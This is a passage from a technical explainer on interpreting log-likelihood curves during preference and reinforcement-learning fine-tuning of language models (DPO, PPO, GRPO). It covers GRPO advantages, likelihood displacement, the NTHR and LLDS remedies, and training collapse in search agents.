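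The evaluation in *DPO-Shift* illustrates the problem. The paper reports perplexity on held-out chosen responses as evidence for its method, with 4.475 for f at 0.95 and 18.996 for DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-likelihood per token, so it measures the same thing as the chosen curve in different units. The two values correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.22 and 0.05. The paper also reports a win rate, but the judge saw a reference answer from the dataset and was told to consider how close each response came to it. This favours a model trained to keep the chosen responses likely, so neither result is independent evidence that the answers are better.

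A run with better-looking curves can score lower. On Pythia-2.8B, uncalibrated DDRO left the band and failed to split the curves, but it had the highest average score of any run on that model, 29.63. Calibration brought the curves closer to splitting but lowered the average to 28.28.

After changing the loss, a developer should give more weight to measurements that the new term doesn't target. Held-out unrelated responses can reveal damage that a stable chosen curve doesn't show, as they did for IPO in the Pythia-410M runs. If the new term raises the likelihood of the chosen responses, the developer should also check the rejected curve, since it may be rising too. Every comparison should include the starting model's score, because without it, a run that the new loss only kept from getting worse is easy to mistake for evidence of a better method. The developer should choose between the old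 loss and the new one by having a judge evaluate answers sampled from the model, without showing the judge the chosen responses.

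## Reading the curves when responses are sampled during training

Every curve so far has followed responses that existed before training began. Many methods instead have the policy write new responses throughout training, score them and learn from the scores. The average log-likelihood of each batch is then computed on different texts at different steps, so it can change because the model has changed, the responses have changed, or both.

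Suppose that at step 100 a model solves only easy maths problems, and its correct answers have an average log-likelihood of −40. By step 200, those answers have risen to −36. Correct answers to harder problems have risen from −100 to −90, and they now make up half of the correct answers in each batch. The batch average for correct answers has dropped from −40 to −63, even though every answer has become more likely.

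The average can also rise when the responses are not improving. The expected log-likelihood of a model's own samples is the negative of its entropy, whatever the quality of the samples. A model that gave the same wrong answer with probability 1 would reach zero, the highest possible value.

### Scoring the same responses before and after an update

The remedy is to save the sampled responses and score them again with the updated model. This divides the change in the batch average into two parts:

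- **Change in the model**: the old responses' average under the new model, minus their average under the old model.
- **Change in the data**: the new responses' average under the new model, minus the old responses' average under the new model.

Many training methods already compute the first score, so the second requires one more pass through the model. Both scores should come from the training code, because the faster software that generates the responses can give slightly different probabilities, and that difference could be mistaken for an effect of the update.

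Scoring around one update doesn't show how small changes add up over a run, so a developer also needs a fixed probe set. Before training, the starting model answers a few hundred held-out prompts, and the developer grades the answers and keeps them. For the correct answers to one prompt, the expected change is

average change in log-likelihood = log( p_new / p_old ) − KL( old correct answers ‖ new correct answers )

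Here p is the model's accuracy on the prompt, and the KL term measures how much the distribution over correct answers alone has changed. If accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the first term is 0.47. If the KL term is 5, the log-likelihood of the old correct answers falls by about 4.5 on average, even though the model now solves the problem more often. A long decline in this curve is therefore weak evidence of harm.

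For one small update, the KL term is negligible, so the average change is close to the change in log accuracy. A clear fall then means the update made the model worse at that prompt. This holds for correct answers that the update didn't train on, so it is worth sampling a few extra and setting them aside.

### On-policy and off-policy preference pairs

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (April 2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues compared training on fresh samples with training on a fixed dataset. In one group of experiments, the shortest answer was the best. They tested ordinary offline DPO, an on-policy version of DPO that uses a reward model to build new pairs from the current policy's samples, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. In the "skewed" task, most responses in the preference data were much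 shorter than the reference model's own.

| Method | Shortest answer: final length, hours | Skewed data: final length, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1.0, 1.3 | 11.8, 0.12 |
| On-policy DPO | 1.0, 0.4 | 0.0, 0.4 |
| PPO | 20.5, 4.84 | 15.8, 7.26 |

On-policy DPO did at least as well as the other methods on both tasks, although offline DPO's result on the skewed data varied widely between runs. All the methods performed about equally well when the best response length was close to the reference model's usual length. Fresh samples helped most when good answers were unlikely under the reference model.

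The researchers also varied how stale the samples were by drawing larger batches and dividing them into more updates. Staler samples led to lower rewards with two reinforcement learning methods on AlpacaFarm. But PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, so reusing samples wasn't always harmful.

The likelihood curves in Tajwar and colleagues' paper come from offline training, so they don't show what on-policy DPO does to a pair of responses. Under DPO, both curves fell for Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, but they moved in opposite directions for Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. The researchers suggest this happened because the UltraFeedback responses came from models of different ability, and so differed more from each other, and because Mistral had enough capacity to separate them. In a toy problem with ten-token responses, IPO moved the curves in opposite directions when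 there were few prompts but lowered both when there were many.

Another possible explanation is that the Pythia model wrote its own pairs, while other models wrote the UltraFeedback pairs. By the KL argument, held-out, unmodified samples from the reference model must lose log-likelihood on average. But SFT on the chosen responses raised both curves on AlpacaFarm, which can't happen on average with such samples. The sampling settings may have favoured likely tokens, or the pairs may have differed from the reference model's output in some other way.

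Yan and colleagues' maths experiment is a cleaner comparison because it changed the source of the responses but kept the model the same. Only fully on-policy data lowered the chosen curve. However, those pairs were on-policy only at the start of training, and became samples from an older model as the policy changed.

### Group relative policy optimization

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, samples several answers to each prompt and scores them. It then pushes each answer up or down according to its *advantage*:

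advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If correct answers score 1 and incorrect ones 0, a group of eight gives these advantages:

| Correct answers | Each correct answer | Each incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | No push | No push |

The upward and downward pushes in a group add up to zero. When scores can fall between 0 and 1, even the direction of an answer's push depends on its group. An answer that scores 0.6 is pushed up if the group's average is 0.5 and down if the average is 0.7.

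Each push acts on the gradient of that answer's log-likelihood, so the one-step calculation for preference pairs extends to groups. For a small step, the change in answer i is

change in answer i ≈ η × sum over answers j of ( c_j × advantage_j × ⟨g_i, g_j⟩ )

The factor c_j depends on how the code handles answer length. The formula in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) divides each answer's push by that answer's length, so a 100-token answer gets five times the push of a 500-token answer with the same advantage. Other versions divide every push by the total number of tokens in the group, which removes this difference.

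### Correct answers that barely gain

An incorrect answer can cancel the increase in a correct answer's log-likelihood if its gradient is large and similar to the correct answer's. Deng, Ren and colleagues (May 2025) tested how often this happens in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. For each maths question, they sampled eight answers and kept the question only if some were correct and some weren't. They made one GRPO update on that question alone, measured the average change in the log-likelihood of its correct answers, and reset the model before the next question.

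In DeepSeek-1.5B, the correct answers became less likely for a significant share of the questions. In two small Qwen models, the likelihood of many answers barely changed. The researchers call both outcomes *lazy likelihood displacement*. The term is broader than likelihood displacement because it also covers rises below a small threshold, so a report of it doesn't necessarily mean that any likelihood fell.

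Resetting the model separates the effect of each group from interference by other questions. But the test scores the same answers that the update trained on, and eight samples give only a rough estimate of the best direction. A small enough step along the exact gradient, averaged over all possible answers, would raise accuracy on the question. So a fall in this test points to an unrepresentative group or too large a step rather than a flaw in the objective.

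When Deng and colleagues removed the downward pushes, the likelihood of correct answers generally rose much more than under GRPO, though for some answers on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B it rose less. Trained this way, that model averaged 39.84% across five maths tests, compared with 41.14% for GRPO. As with preference pairs, making good answers more likely didn't guarantee better performance.

The incorrect answers to the most affected questions were often nearly right. For example, one question was how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. The incorrect answer listed the primes correctly but left out 29 in a later step and gave 8 instead of 9. GRPO pushes down the likelihood of the whole answer, including the steps it shares with correct answers.

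The proposed remedy, NTHR, reduces the penalty on an incorrect answer's tokens when their internal representations and prediction errors resemble those of tokens in correct answers. In the one-update test, it increased the log-likelihood gains of correct answers in all three models, and it did so more than sparing the same number of random tokens. Average test scores also rose, from 41.14% to 41.94% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 33.88% to 36.30% on Qwen2.5-3B.

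Those gains are less certain than the likelihood results. Qwen2.5-3B's score on AMC, a set of competition problems, rose from 35.0% to 47.5%. AMC scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 questions, so five more correct answers account for the whole improvement in the average. The score on the much larger MATH500 test fell by one point.

### A collapse in search agents

Several of the same researchers reported a more severe form in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, December 2025). They studied models that answer questions by writing search queries, reading the retrieved documents and searching again if necessary. The log-likelihood counts only the tokens the model wrote, because different answers retrieve different text and including it would distort the comparison.

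In the run they describe in detail, the collapse had three phases:

1. **Stagnation.** The reward rose, but the log-likelihood of correct responses stayed nearly constant.
2. **Slow decline.** From about step 60 to step 120, the log-likelihood fell steadily while the reward kept rising and the gradients stayed stable.
3. **Collapse.** After about step 120, the log-likelihood dropped sharply, the reward began to fall and the gradients exploded.

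It is unclear from the description whether this curve follows fixed responses or new ones in each batch. If the responses were new, rising entropy, which the researchers also observed, would account for part of the decline. Response length and the number of valid searches stayed nearly constant, so longer responses don't explain the decline.

A before-and-after test gives clearer evidence. The researchers took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at several points in training and repeated the one-update procedure on the first 50 training questions, excluding those whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. Between steps 120 and 140, correct responses became less likely for more than half of the remaining questions. The sample is small, and this result doesn't show how much the likelihood fell.

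According to the paper's analysis, a fall is more likely when the model gives incorrect responses a low probability, which makes its prediction errors on them larger. It is also more likely when the internal representations of incorrect responses resemble those of correct ones. Both conditions were present. After step 80, incorrect responses were consistently less likely than correct ones, and by step 140 about 60% of them began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response. In one case, two responses used almost identical searches to find the winner of a rugby league final. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other "North Queensland", which was marked wrong.

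Deng and colleagues describe a spiral in which less likely responses produce larger harmful updates, which make later responses even less likely. Prediction errors alone can't sustain this spiral because they level off. The error on a token with probability p is 1 − p, so it grows from 0.1 to 0.9 as p drops from 0.9 to 0.1, but can then grow by only another 0.1. GRPO also multiplies the push on each token by the token's current probability divided by its probability when sampled. For correct responses, the push stops once this ratio passes an upper limit, but for incorrect responses the ratio has only a lower limit. If a token in an incorrect response had probability 0.001 when sampled and now has probability 0.01, the push on it is ten times as strong.

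The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty for responses with an advantage of zero or more. For each action, such as one search query, it compares every token's current log-likelihood with its value at sampling. If the action as a whole has become less likely, the penalty is the sum of the decreases, ignoring tokens that became more likely. Token changes of −0.3, −0.2 and +0.1 give a penalty of 0.5 before scaling, but changes of −0.3, −0.2 and +0.6 give none. The penalty is also zero on the first update after sampling because the model hasn't changed yet.

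The table shows the average share of exactly matching answers on seven question-answering datasets.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Base | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 39.6% | 48.3% |

The GRPO scores come from the best checkpoints before collapse, so the comparison isn't with collapsed models. A variant that penalises answer tokens less raised the 3B Base model's score to 44.0%. The paper reports this as a 45.2% relative improvement, but the relative increase from 31.2% to 44.0% is 41%. The larger figure is consistent with a baseline of 30.3%, the score after training on only one of the two datasets. The variant also made the model search more than twice per question instead of once, which probably explains much of its extra gain.

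Without the penalty, one run collapsed at around step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it. These results are good evidence that the penalty stabilises training, but weaker evidence that falling likelihood was the original cause of the collapse, because the penalty also limits how far each update can move the policy. Other researchers attribute such collapses to the mismatch between generation and training software.

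### What carries over from preference pairs

The log-likelihoods of a saved set of correct and incorrect answers can still show any of the three patterns after an update. The same shapes mean something different in a plot of batch averages, because the texts being averaged change from batch to batch.

The margin is harder to apply to GRPO, which has no fixed chosen response and no pairs. The gap between the average correct and average incorrect answer in a batch depends partly on length and on which questions the model currently gets right. Reward accuracy has no direct counterpart either, but developers don't need one because the scores already show how often the sampled answers succeed.

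DPO's push shrinks as the margin grows, but GRPO's advantage depends only on the scores in the group, so GRPO pushes down an already improbable incorrect answer as strongly as a common one. Sampling partly offsets this because the model seldom generates improbable answers. It should also weaken the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely output moves probability to the most likely one. But individual answers in the search runs became so improbable that this protection was evidently limited.

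The warning sign in entropy is also different. In the search agents, entropy rose slowly and then sharply before the collapse, whereas in the DPO runs described earlier it turned down. Because the reward was still rising during the slow decline in likelihood, a developer who watched only the reward would have missed about 60 steps of warning.
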